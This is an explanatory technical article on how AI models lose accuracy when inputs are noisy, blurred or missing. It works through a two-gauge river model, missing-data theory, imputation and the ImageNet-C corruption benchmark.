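# How AI models lose accuracy when input data is missing, noisy or degraded, and why disasters make it worse

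## What counts as a change in data quality, and how the damage is measured

An AI model can lose accuracy when the data it receives in use are noisier, blurrier or less complete than its training data. The loss can be slight or total. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three programs that look for people in aerial search photographs. Each program found at least 74% of the people in clear daylight images, but none found anyone when the same images were darkened to a dim dusk exposure.

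Developers train and test such a model before anybody relies on it. In training, they collect examples with the right answers, such as photographs with a box around each person, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. In testing, they run the trained model on examples they kept out of training and compare its outputs with the known answers. Once the model is in use, the inputs are new and usually nobody has the answers yet.

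A test score is an average over a sample, so it estimates accuracy only for the kind of data the sample came from. A test on a million sharp photographs, for example, measures accuracy only on sharp photographs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. X is the inputs, Y is the answers, and P(X, Y) is how often each combination of the two occurs. If training, testing and use all draw on the same P(X, Y), the average error on the sample converges on the true average error as the sample grows. If P(X, Y) is different in use, this convergence is not guaranteed, however large the test set.

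### Three things that can change

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in P(X, Y), the joint probability of inputs and answers. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model that trained on pictures of dogs sitting on grass and then receives one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the right answer is still "dog". In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when households install solar panels and no longer draw the same power from the grid on an equally hot afternoon.

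A data-quality shift is a change between training and use in how well the inputs are measured, while the thing to be predicted stays the same. The closest established term is "measurement shift", from Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They treat the model's input as an underlying scene recorded by a measuring system. For example, if a hospital buys a different scanner, the same tumour produces a different image. They argue that in such cases the model only needs to recover from the altered image the features it used before, without learning new concepts. This requires the image to still contain that information. Data-quality shift is a broader category because it also includes gaps and black frames, from which nothing can be recovered.

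A change in the population differs from a change in data quality, though the two can look identical on a monitoring screen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software step that matches subscribers to their listening records may have failed and filled the blanks with zeros, in which case subscribers' plans haven't changed.

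The second case also shows why a data-quality shift need not be a covariate shift for the model. The relation between true listening and leaving has not changed, but the model receives only recorded listening. A recorded zero used to mean an inactive subscriber and now often means a lost record, so the relation between *recorded* listening and leaving has changed.

Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's current F1 score without fresh answers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A method that assumes the population has changed was off by only 0.01 when subscribers' behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the records had broken. A method that makes the opposite assumption was off by 0.05 for broken records and 0.41 for changed behaviour. For broken records, assuming that nothing had happened gave an error of 0.09, which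 is smaller than the first method's 0.16.

### Forms of bad data

| Form | What happens to the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each value is off by a different, unpredictable amount | Grain in a photograph from a phone at night |
| Constant bias | Every value is off by the same amount | A thermometer that always reads two degrees high |
| Drift | The error grows over time | A pressure sensor that reads a little higher each month as it ages |
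| Blur | Neighbouring points smear together | A picture from a drone that shakes in the wind |
| Low resolution | Fine detail disappears | A satellite image in which a house covers two pixels |
| Stuck reading | The last value repeats | A water-level float that jams on debris |
| Gap | Some values are absent | A radio link that drops out for an hour |
| Delay | Old values stand in for current ones | A daily summary that fails to refresh for a week |
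| Lost feed | A whole source goes silent | A weather satellite that stops transmitting |

Several of these are hard to spot. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that a biased or stuck channel can keep producing plausible numbers.

Researchers usually study such faults by deliberately damaging good test data in a controlled way. This damage is called a corruption, its strength on a stated scale is its severity, and the model's score on the undamaged data is its clean accuracy. Windmann and colleagues corrupt only the past readings that go into a forecasting model and leave the future values it has to predict unchanged, so any extra error comes from the inputs. Their severity scale runs from 0 to 1. At 1, random noise is as large as the sensor's ordinary variation (one standard deviation), and a gap removes half of the input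 period. They chose most of these end points to make datasets comparable, and the scale does not estimate how badly sensors fail in the field.

### Missing values

The reason data is missing matters as much as how much is missing. Let the mask m be a list with one entry for each input, 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. The standard classification, which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976, sorts gaps by what the probability of m depends on.

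- **Missing completely at random.** The probability is P(m), whatever the values are. *MVIAnalyzer* (2025) gives the random failure of a sensor as its example. Such gaps leave less data but do not skew what remains.
- **Missing at random.** Despite the name, the gaps have a pattern, but it depends only on values somebody did record. Fan (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, describes a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women do, for reasons unconnected with the weight itself. Sex is on the form, so an analyst can correct for it.
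- **Missing not at random.** The probability depends on the missing values themselves. In Fan's examples heavier people decline to give their weight and high earners hide their income. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) uses the term "self-masking" for the case where a value's own size makes it go missing. A flood that destroys the gauge measuring it is self-masking in the plainest sense.

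Sensor failure can produce more than one kind of missing data. *MVIAnalyzer* gives sensor failure as its example of data missing purely by chance, while Fan reports that sensor breakdowns and shutdowns in chemical plants typically count as missing not at random. If a river gauge's battery dies at a random time, the gap in the data is unrelated to the water level, but if the river washes the gauge away, the gap is evidence of high water.

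Most models cannot run with a blank in the input, so each missing value needs a substitute. Filling in substitutes is called imputation. The substitute may be zero, the training average, the last reading, or an estimate from the other inputs. Fan points out that averages preserve the overall mean but make the data look less variable than they are, and that zeros introduce a bias unless the true mean is zero. A single substitute also hides the uncertainty about the real value. Multiple imputation addresses this by creating several plausible completed datasets, analysing each and combining the results, but it takes more computation.

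Once a missing value is filled in, it looks the same as a genuine reading of the same size. Supplying the mask as an extra input lets the model tell them apart. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, tested this on 19 datasets from which they deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They combined four ways of filling the gaps with three kinds of predictive model, with and without the mask. More elaborate imputation barely helped the strongest predictor. The mask helped even though random gaps carry no information, presumably because the models no longer had to work out which values had been filled in.

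This result may not carry over to data-quality shift, because Le Morvan and Varoquaux's training data had gaps at the same rate as their test data. A model trained only on complete records has never seen a mask with a 1 in it, so it has not learned how to respond to one.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, examined what happens when the pattern of missing data changes after training. In their example, a regional healthcare provider in the United States had records that listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public-health figures, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records did not distinguish a missing vaccination record from no vaccination. If the provider added one question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share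 would rise sharply without any change in anybody's health.

Zhou and colleagues proved that when a mask is available, this change is an ordinary covariate shift and the best possible predictor stays the same, provided the gaps are random or depend only on fields that are always complete. If there is no mask, a linear model that was optimal before the change can make far larger errors than always guessing the average answer would.

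### Measures of loss

The usual measure for a detection program is recall, the share of real targets it finds. If the test images contain 337 people and the program finds 251, recall is 0.745. False alarms lower precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, but do not affect recall. Both measures depend on a cut-off, because a detector gives every candidate a confidence score and reports only those that score above it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the cut-off on clean images and kept it fixed, since a search crew cannot retune its detector mid-mission.

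The common measure for forecasts of a quantity is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 adds as much as a hundred errors of 1.

Neither number shows by itself how much of the error is due to bad data. For that, Windmann and colleagues divide one error by the other:

degradation ratio = MSE on degraded inputs ÷ MSE on clean inputs

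A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. For recall, the measure is the relative drop, (clean − degraded) ÷ clean, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of one half.

The ratio and the absolute error can rank models differently. The table below gives figures from Windmann and colleagues' test on 862 freeway sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. DLinear is a simple linear forecaster, and PatchTST is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecaster that users apply without further training, and the forecaster in the last row repeats the previous day's values. For each forecaster, the ratio and the faulty-input error are for whichever of eight faults hurt it most, averaged over severities.

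| Forecaster | MSE, clean inputs | Degradation ratio | MSE, faulty inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
| Repeat previous day | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |

PatchTST's error grows by 68% and DLinear's by only 18%, yet PatchTST still makes smaller errors on faulty data because its error on clean data was so much lower. Repeating the previous day has the second-best ratio but the worst error in both conditions, because its error on clean data is already so high that the fault adds relatively little. For choosing among these four models for a road network with bad sensors, the last column is a better guide than the ratio, which measures how sensitive a model is to the fault.

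Clean error alone can mislead, even when comparing models of the same design. Windmann and colleagues trained and selected PatchTST three times on air-quality data from Beijing, using different random starting points. Clean error ranged only from 0.330 to 0.338, but the degradation ratios were 1.35, 1.38 and 3.46.

The remaining measure is calibration, which *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) defines as the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is correct. Of a thousand answers given at 80% confidence, about 800 should be right. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) adds the share of wrong answers that were given with high confidence. If either figure rises when inputs are corrupted, users are getting worse answers without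 a matching drop in the model's confidence.

Confidence tends to fall with image quality. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corrupted images with good images of unfamiliar varieties of known categories, at equal loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence more, by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar varieties. Calibration error, however, is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent image models tend to be underconfident on clean images, and that as corruption gets worse, their calibration error falls along with their accuracy. This is probably because accuracy drops towards a confidence level that was too low to begin with.

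A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that leaves no visible sign in the model's output. One kind is an overconfident wrong answer. Another is an empty output, which no confidence measure can catch. For example, a detector that misses every person in a dark frame draws no boxes, so it produces no confidence scores. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the operator cannot tell that frame from a picture of empty ground.

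## A worked example with two river gauges

A model with two inputs is enough to show where the extra error comes from when data get worse. Suppose the model estimates the level of a river, S, from two gauges. Let S be the height above the river's normal level, counted in standard deviations, so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A value of 3 is then a serious flood. Each gauge reports the true level plus a random error of its own:

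X₁ = S + N₁

X₂ = S + N₂

During training both errors have a variance of 0.1, and neither depends on the river or on the other gauge. The model is a weighted sum of the readings, w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and training consists of choosing the two weights. The model misses the true level by

S − w₁X₁ − w₂X₂ = (1 − w₁ − w₂)S − w₁N₁ − w₂N₂

The parts on the right are independent, so their average squares add up. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the two noise variances,

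MSE = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂

Raising the weights from zero makes the model follow the river more closely, but it also lets more noise through. The best compromise gives each gauge a weight in proportion to 1/v:

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) ÷ (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

lowest MSE = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

With both variances at 0.1, each weight is 10/21, or 0.476, and the MSE is 1/21, or 0.048. The weights add up to a little less than 1 because an unusually high reading is probably high partly by chance.

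### More noise in one gauge

Now suppose gauge 1 ages and its noise variance rises to 1, equal to the river's own variance, while the river behaves as before. If nobody retrains the model, its weights stay at 0.476 and its MSE becomes 0.002 + 0.227 + 0.023 = 0.252, about five times what it was. Noise from gauge 1 contributes 0.227 of that total.

A model refitted to the new noise would give gauge 1 a weight of only 0.083 and gauge 2 a weight of 0.833, and its MSE would be 0.083. Refitting therefore removes 0.168 of the 0.204 that the ageing gauge added to the error, or about four fifths. This part is mismatch, because the old weights were fitted to the gauge before it aged. The other 0.036 is lost information, which no choice of weights can recover.

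The same holds for any model. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about robots whose cameras provide less than their software expects, uses a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone could produce the degraded readings from the good ones by adding noise or deleting parts, the best possible rule for the degraded readings cannot beat the best possible rule for the good ones, because anyone with the good readings could degrade them and apply the other rule. The result only rules out recovering what the inputs do not contain. A third gauge, or the readings from an hour ago, may carry some of the information gauge 1 has lost, so *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* recommends measuring the loss by experiment.

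*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports one such experiment, on an event detector with eight sensors. The score is AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random event above a random non-event, so 0.5 is guessing. With four sensors removed, an ordinary detector fell from 1.000 to 0.741, while one trained with randomly disabled sensors scored 0.982. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from mismatch. With seven sensors removed, the same training raised AUC only from 0.543 to 0.586. The one remaining sensor probably does not carry enough information, although a detector trained specifically for it might do somewhat better.

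Retraining can also fail because of a method's design. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), one method for building medical images from X-ray data failed on noisier scans but recovered after retraining with matching noise. Two other methods did not recover, because their design ties them rigidly to noise-free data.

*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction for medical models, between measurements that are equally imprecise during development and use and measurements whose precision changes in between. Equal imprecision makes a model worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but its predicted risks still match the real ones on average. A change in precision can also make the predicted risks wrong, and in the paper's simulations the errors were large enough that the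 model might no longer be clinically useful. Similarly, using the old weights with the noisy gauge makes the river model's predictions too extreme. For every unit above normal that it predicts, the river is on average only 0.82 units above normal.

### Training with added noise

If developers expect a gauge to get noisier, they can add artificial noise to its readings during training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does to a model. For small noise of variance η² on every input, training on the noisy inputs is equivalent to training on the original ones while minimising

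MSE + η² × (sum of the squared slopes)

averaged over the data, where a slope is how much the output changes when one input changes by one unit. The added term penalises models that react strongly to their inputs. Bishop's concern was overfitting, where a model learns the accidents of its training sample, but the formula also applies to worsening sensors. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, and the formula is exact for noise of any size. With an extra variance of 0.9 on gauge 1 alone, it gives 0.048 + 0.9 × 0.476² = 0.252, as before.

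The formula also explains how a model can be accurate on clean data and very inaccurate on noisy data. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, trained several models to forecast the force of people's footsteps from sensors under their feet. On a scale where 1 is the variance of the signal, a linear model's error was 0.246 on clean inputs and rose to 6.13 when Subramanian added noise as large as each sensor's ordinary variation. By the formula, the model's squared weights must add up to about 6, against 0.45 for the two gauges. The model was a ridge regression, which already penalizes squared weights, so the penalty was evidently far too weak for this much noise.

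Training with added noise makes the model less accurate if the gauge never degrades. Suppose developers add variance 0.9 to gauge 1 during training. The model learns the refitted weights, and its MSE is 0.083 once gauge 1 ages. But while both gauges are still good, its MSE is 0.077 instead of 0.048. Developers also need to add the noise to the gauge that will degrade. If they add it to both because they don't know which will fail, each weight falls to one third, although the model needs to rely less on gauge 1 and more on gauge 2 when gauge 1 ages. The MSE is then 0.133 on good data and 0.233 once gauge 1 ages, only slightly better than the 0.252 without added noise.

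### A failed gauge during a flood

Now suppose gauge 1 stops reporting and the software fills the gap with the training average, which is 0. The model still multiplies gauge 2 by 0.476, so it responds to the river about half as strongly as it should. Its MSE is 0.297. A model fitted to gauge 2 alone would give that gauge a weight of 0.909 and have an MSE of 0.091.

| Gauge 1 | MSE, old weights | MSE, refitted | Added by mismatch | Added by lost information |
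|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (noise variance 0.1) | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy (noise variance 1) | 0.252 | 0.083 | 0.168 | 0.036 |
| Missing, filled with 0 | 0.297 | 0.091 | 0.206 | 0.043 |

These are averages over all river levels, and most of the time the river is near normal. At a particular level s, the expected squared errors are

both gauges good: 0.0023s² + 0.045

gauge 1 filled with 0: 0.274s² + 0.023

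At the normal level, s = 0, the filled model is more accurate than the model with two good gauges, because the substitute value is exactly right and has no noise. The filled model stays more accurate while the river is within about 0.29 standard deviations of normal, which is about 23% of the time if its levels follow a bell curve.

In a flood with s = 3, the filled model predicts 1.43 on average. Its expected squared error is 2.49, about 38 times the 0.066 of the model with two good gauges. Averaged over all levels, the same failure makes the error only about 6 times as large. The difference comes from the s² term. A good gauge would read about s, but the substitute is 0, so the input is wrong by about s. The model multiplies this by its weight, and the result is squared, so doubling the river's distance from normal roughly quadruples the squared error. A test on ordinary days would therefore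 make the substitute look much safer than it is, especially if high water is what destroys the gauge.

The filled model's predictions also vary less, with a variance of 0.25 compared with 0.95 when both gauges work, so a flood appears in the output as a moderately wet week. Subramanian found a similar pattern in the footstep data. Replacing half of each input period with sensor averages raised a transformer's error from 0.179 to 0.608. Yet the model's uncertainty, the usual warning sign, fell by more than half, from 0.0295 to 0.0136. Subramanian measured uncertainty by running the model eight times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. Average values probably make those outputs more alike.

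### Why decline can be sudden

Many systems turn a number into a yes or no, which can make the decline much more abrupt. Suppose a flood alarm sounds whenever the predicted level exceeds 2, and the river stands at 3. With two good gauges, the prediction averages 2.86 and varies by about 0.21, so the alarm sounds more than 99.99% of the time. With gauge 1 filled, the prediction averages half as much, 1.43, and varies by about 0.15, so the alarm sounds less than 0.01% of the time.

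The same arithmetic applies to the confidence threshold of a program that looks for people in photographs. Suppose the scores of real people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and worsening images push the average score down in equal steps:

| Average score, relative to the threshold | Recall |
|---|---|
| 2 above | 98% |
| 1 above | 84% |
| At the threshold | 50% |
| 1 below | 16% |
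| 2 below | 2% |

The first step down lowers recall by 14 percentage points, and each of the next two lowers it by 34. A mild corruption can look harmless because most scores can fall a little without crossing the threshold, but a slightly stronger one eliminates most detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), reviewing earlier work on road scenes, likewise concludes that detectors with a fixed threshold fail on unfamiliar data mainly by missing objects.

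Some of this loss comes from using a threshold that suits the old scores. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that rates each image's quality and lowers the threshold when it is poor. Recall per image rose modestly, from 0.428 to 0.474 in one comparison and from 0.605 to 0.627 in another, with some loss of precision. Vinaykumar and Kamasani keep their thresholds fixed. They acknowledge that this can exaggerate a failure, and they report each main result alongside a score that does not depend on any one threshold.

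Scores do not always fall gradually, however. *ContextShift* (2026) changed the surroundings of objects but not the image quality. Objects that the detectors still found kept nearly the same high scores. Most of the others received no usable box and therefore had no score, so lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. The bell curve therefore models only one way detection can collapse. A developer can check whether it applies by looking at the scores just below the threshold.

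### Choosing a substitute for a missing reading

The failed gauge did so much damage because the model had been trained without gaps and 0 was a poor substitute for the missing reading. A better substitute needs no retraining. When gauge 1 fails, its reading can be estimated from gauge 2 as 0.909 × X₂. With this estimate, the old model predicts 0.476 × (0.909X₂ + X₂) = 0.909X₂, which is exactly what the model refitted to gauge 2 would predict. The MSE falls from 0.297 to 0.091, which removes all of the mismatch.

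Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, show that this works for linear models in general. Filling each gap with its expected value, given everything the model can still observe, gives the best possible prediction. For curved relationships it generally doesn't. Suppose damage equals the square of the reading, and the missing reading is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Its expected value is 2, so filling the gap with that value predicts damage of 4. But the expected damage is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that the resulting error is small when the relationship is nearly straight or the missing value is easy to guess, and can be large when neither is true.

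Their main theorem is that almost any substitute, even a constant, allows the best possible prediction if the model trains on data with gaps filled in the same way, is flexible enough and has unlimited examples. This seems to contradict the gauge example, since the theorem holds for every pattern of missing data, including data missing not at random. If each pair of gauge readings is plotted as a point on a plane, complete pairs spread over the whole plane, while pairs with a missing gauge 1 reading filled in as 0 all lie on the line X₁ = 0. A genuine reading almost never equals exactly 0, so a flexible model can treat 0 as a sign of a gap and apply a separate rule to those pairs.

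This separate rule creates a sudden jump, which is hard to learn. If gauge 2 reads 3 and gauge 1 reads 0.001, the best prediction is about 1.43, since the true value is probably between the two readings. If gauge 1's reading is missing and the software fills in 0, the best prediction is 2.73. A linear model cannot make that jump, and a flexible one needs many examples to learn it. Le Morvan and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated inputs, half of them deleted, and 100,000 training examples. Among the methods that fill gaps before predicting, a network that learned both steps together did best. When a value's size affected whether it went missing, adding the mask clearly improved the models that filled gaps with averages or estimates.

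The theorem gives no guarantee if the gaps a model meets in use differ from those in training. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested that case on 36 datasets, with 10% or 30% of values missing in training and between 10% and 70% in testing. Filling gaps with averages kept 70% of the accuracy that models reached on complete data. MissForest, a much more elaborate method, kept 69%. A network that learned filling and prediction together kept 82%. On average, it beat the best conventional method only when at least half of the values were missing in testing. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when gaps rose from 30% in training to 50% in testing, but 1.5 points lower when they rose from 10% to 30%. Salvador and colleagues also found that accurate filling was only weakly related to accurate prediction.

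### When the pattern of gaps changes

Zhou and colleagues call such a change "missingness shift", and one of their examples closely resembles the river with two gauges. Two inputs are copies of the same quantity. In training, the first copy is nearly always missing and the second nearly always present. In use this is reversed, and missing values appear as zeros, with no mask to identify them. A linear model learns to put all its weight on the second copy, which then disappears. In the limit, it does no better than always guessing the average, even though the first copy has a good reading.

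A model can do even worse than that if it relies on two large effects that cancel out. Suppose one input raises the prediction by about as much as another lowers it. If the software replaces one of them with zero, nothing offsets the other.

In a simulation of the two copies with missing rates of 90% and 10%, the unadjusted linear model had an error of 1.259, where guessing the average would give an error of 1. A linear model trained on the new pattern had an error of 0.178. Zhou and colleagues devised a correction that doesn't need correct answers for the new data. It compares how often each input is non-zero before and after the change, works out how much the missing rates have shifted relative to each other, and adjusts the weights. This reduced the error to 0.186, removing nearly all of the error caused by the change.

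XGBoost, a more flexible model that combines many small decision trees, hardly needed the correction. It scored 0.166 without any adjustment, matching its score when trained on the new pattern. About 1% of its training examples had the first copy present and the second missing, which was apparently enough for it to learn to use whichever copy was there. In a simulation where the inputs had opposing effects, however, XGBoost did worse than the corrected linear model, scoring 0.475 compared with 0.209.

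The correction removes mismatch in theory, but it assumes that gaps occur at random and that nothing else has changed. When these assumptions fail, it can add error. Zhou and colleagues tested it on records from two intensive-care units, where neither assumption is likely to hold. When they moved a model that predicts deaths from one hospital to the other, the correction lowered AUC from 0.593 to 0.540 and tripled the squared error. It also made predictions worse in the opposite direction.

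A mask avoids part of this problem, but *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) describes a trade-off. If the absence of a value helps predict the outcome, a model that uses it will be more accurate until the reasons for missing data change. The resulting distortion can then cancel the benefit. In hospitals, for instance, a missing test may mean that the doctor was not worried. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends testing such models on new measurement practices as well as new patients.

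### Estimating what a repair would gain

We can calculate the benefit of repairing gauge 1 in this example because we know the true river level. The repair lowers the MSE by 0.249 on average, but when the river is at 3, it lowers the expected squared error by 2.43, nearly ten times as much. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on current conditions as well as on the fault, and an operator usually has to judge it before the true answers are available.

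Leest and colleagues propose a way to do this with old data whose answers are known. Suppose a customer's age is now missing from 60% of records. They delete age from the old records at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does. Then they give more weight to old records that resemble current customers, comparing only the fields the fault has not affected. They run the model on this altered data to estimate its current accuracy. To estimate how much a repair would improve accuracy, they restore the deleted ages, keep the new weights and run the model again.

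Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets with built-in differences between populations, such as region, and on records of music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The population differences were real, but the researchers introduced the faults: missing fields, stale data and changed definitions. For missing fields in the 12 datasets, the combined method's estimate of current F1 was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 when adjusting only for the population and 0.048 when assuming nothing had changed. The combined method was usually the most accurate. One exception was the F1 score on loans with missing fields, where assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

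The estimates of repair gain held up better. The table gives their average error in F1 for missing fields.

| Method | 12 datasets | Music subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that repair gains nothing | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Reproduce the fault and the population change | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Reproducing the population change lowered the average error for every combination of dataset, type of fault and measure. But in the 12 datasets, most of the improvement came from reproducing the fault, and the weighting added little. Errors in F1 and accuracy also grew as the old and current populations diverged, because the unaffected fields did not capture everything that had changed.

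A simulated twelve-week run on the music subscriptions shows how this could guide repairs. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but fixing that would have gained little. A wrong table of payment types mattered more. In week 9, correcting currency units brought by far the largest gain. The combined method identified this repair but underestimated the gain, while reproducing the fault alone suggested that the repair would do slight harm. In week 12, refreshing stale listening data would have lowered F1. The method also missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

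In the main tests, Leest and colleagues knew which faults were present. When they introduced four faults at once and left some out of the information given to the method, its errors grew with the number left out, but its estimates of repair gain were still more accurate than assuming no gain. They never tested a case where the method misidentified a fault. They also deleted values at random, so their results are little evidence of how the method would handle a gauge that fails because the water is high. The method needs past records that resemble current conditions, and a river authority may have none from a flood of that size.

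## Photographs with noise and blur

The river model has two inputs, while a network that classifies photographs often has about 150,000: the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a 224-by-224 image. Nobody can work out the best weights for such a network on paper, so researchers corrupt test images and count the network's mistakes.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this into a standard test called ImageNet-C. The test applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection labelled in 1,000 categories. Most imitate the effects of a physical cause. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light, impulse noise resembles the effect of bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Later benchmarks,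 including Vinaykumar and Kamasani's for aerial search, apply the same idea to disaster conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each corruption,

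corruption error = network's error rates, summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same severities

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. In fog, for example, AlexNet gets 81.9% of images wrong on average. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has a corruption error of 66 in fog, so it gets about 54% wrong.

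The same conversion gives approximate accuracies for each group of corruptions:

| Images | Corruptions | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 10% | 26% |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 19% | 35% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 23% | 46% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 29% | 46% |
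| All corrupted images | | 21% | 39% |

ResNet-50 was far more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduced their accuracy by similar amounts, 37 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first. ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. They concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images and that robustness itself had barely changed. ResNet-50 does better on a proportional measure, since it kept about half of its clean accuracy and AlexNet kept only 37%.

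Higher accuracy on clean images did not always mean greater robustness. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% compared with 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (mCE), 73.4 compared with 76.7. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, had a clean error of 21.0% and an mCE of 62.2.

### Reliance on fine texture

Noise and blur both damage fine detail more than large shapes. Noise adds false differences between neighbouring pixels. If it affects every pixel independently with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two neighbouring pixels contains noise of about 1.41σ, while the difference between the averages of two 100-pixel patches contains only about 0.14σ. As noise increases, the texture of a dog's fur therefore disappears long before the dog's outline does. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which shrinks the differences between them but hardly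 changes the difference between two large patches.

A network that recognises dogs mainly by their fur will lose accuracy when a photograph is noisy or blurred. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) suggests that networks may treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) observed one network that labelled almost every image with strong noise "bottle", whatever the image contained.

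One experiment tests this explanation more directly. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the styles of various artworks makes texture a less reliable clue to the category, so the network has to rely more on shape. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and repainted images had an mCE of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on ordinary images. Reliance on texture probably accounts for part of the damage, but most of it remained after this training. The repainted images also made the training set more varied, which may have helped by itself.

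Cleaning the images first can remove detail the network needs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on the test images, the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The program was supposed to adjust its strength to the amount of noise, but it apparently also smoothed away subtle details in noise-free images. The gains on noisy images were smaller than the losses on the others.

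### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos and colleagues compared three standard networks with people at classifying images. The volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They gave 82,880 answers over twelve experiments. The networks did about as well as people on greyscale images but considerably worse on blurred or noisy ones.

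The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on distorted images. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. People find the two similar. A network trained on uniform noise beat the volunteers on uniform noise, but one trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on it. Testing the uniform-noise network on salt-and-pepper noise also gave results close to chance.

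More varied training did not solve the problem. Two more networks trained on every distortion except one of the two noise types. They became accurate on the eight distortions they trained on, but reached only 11% to 14% on the one left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test images, as with the old weights in the river model.

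Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels pure black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so these networks may have learned only to ignore pure black and white pixels. That rule is useless when nearly every pixel is slightly wrong. Training on one corruption can also make a network worse at handling others. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise helps against Gaussian noise but reduces accuracy on foggy images and images with altered contrast.

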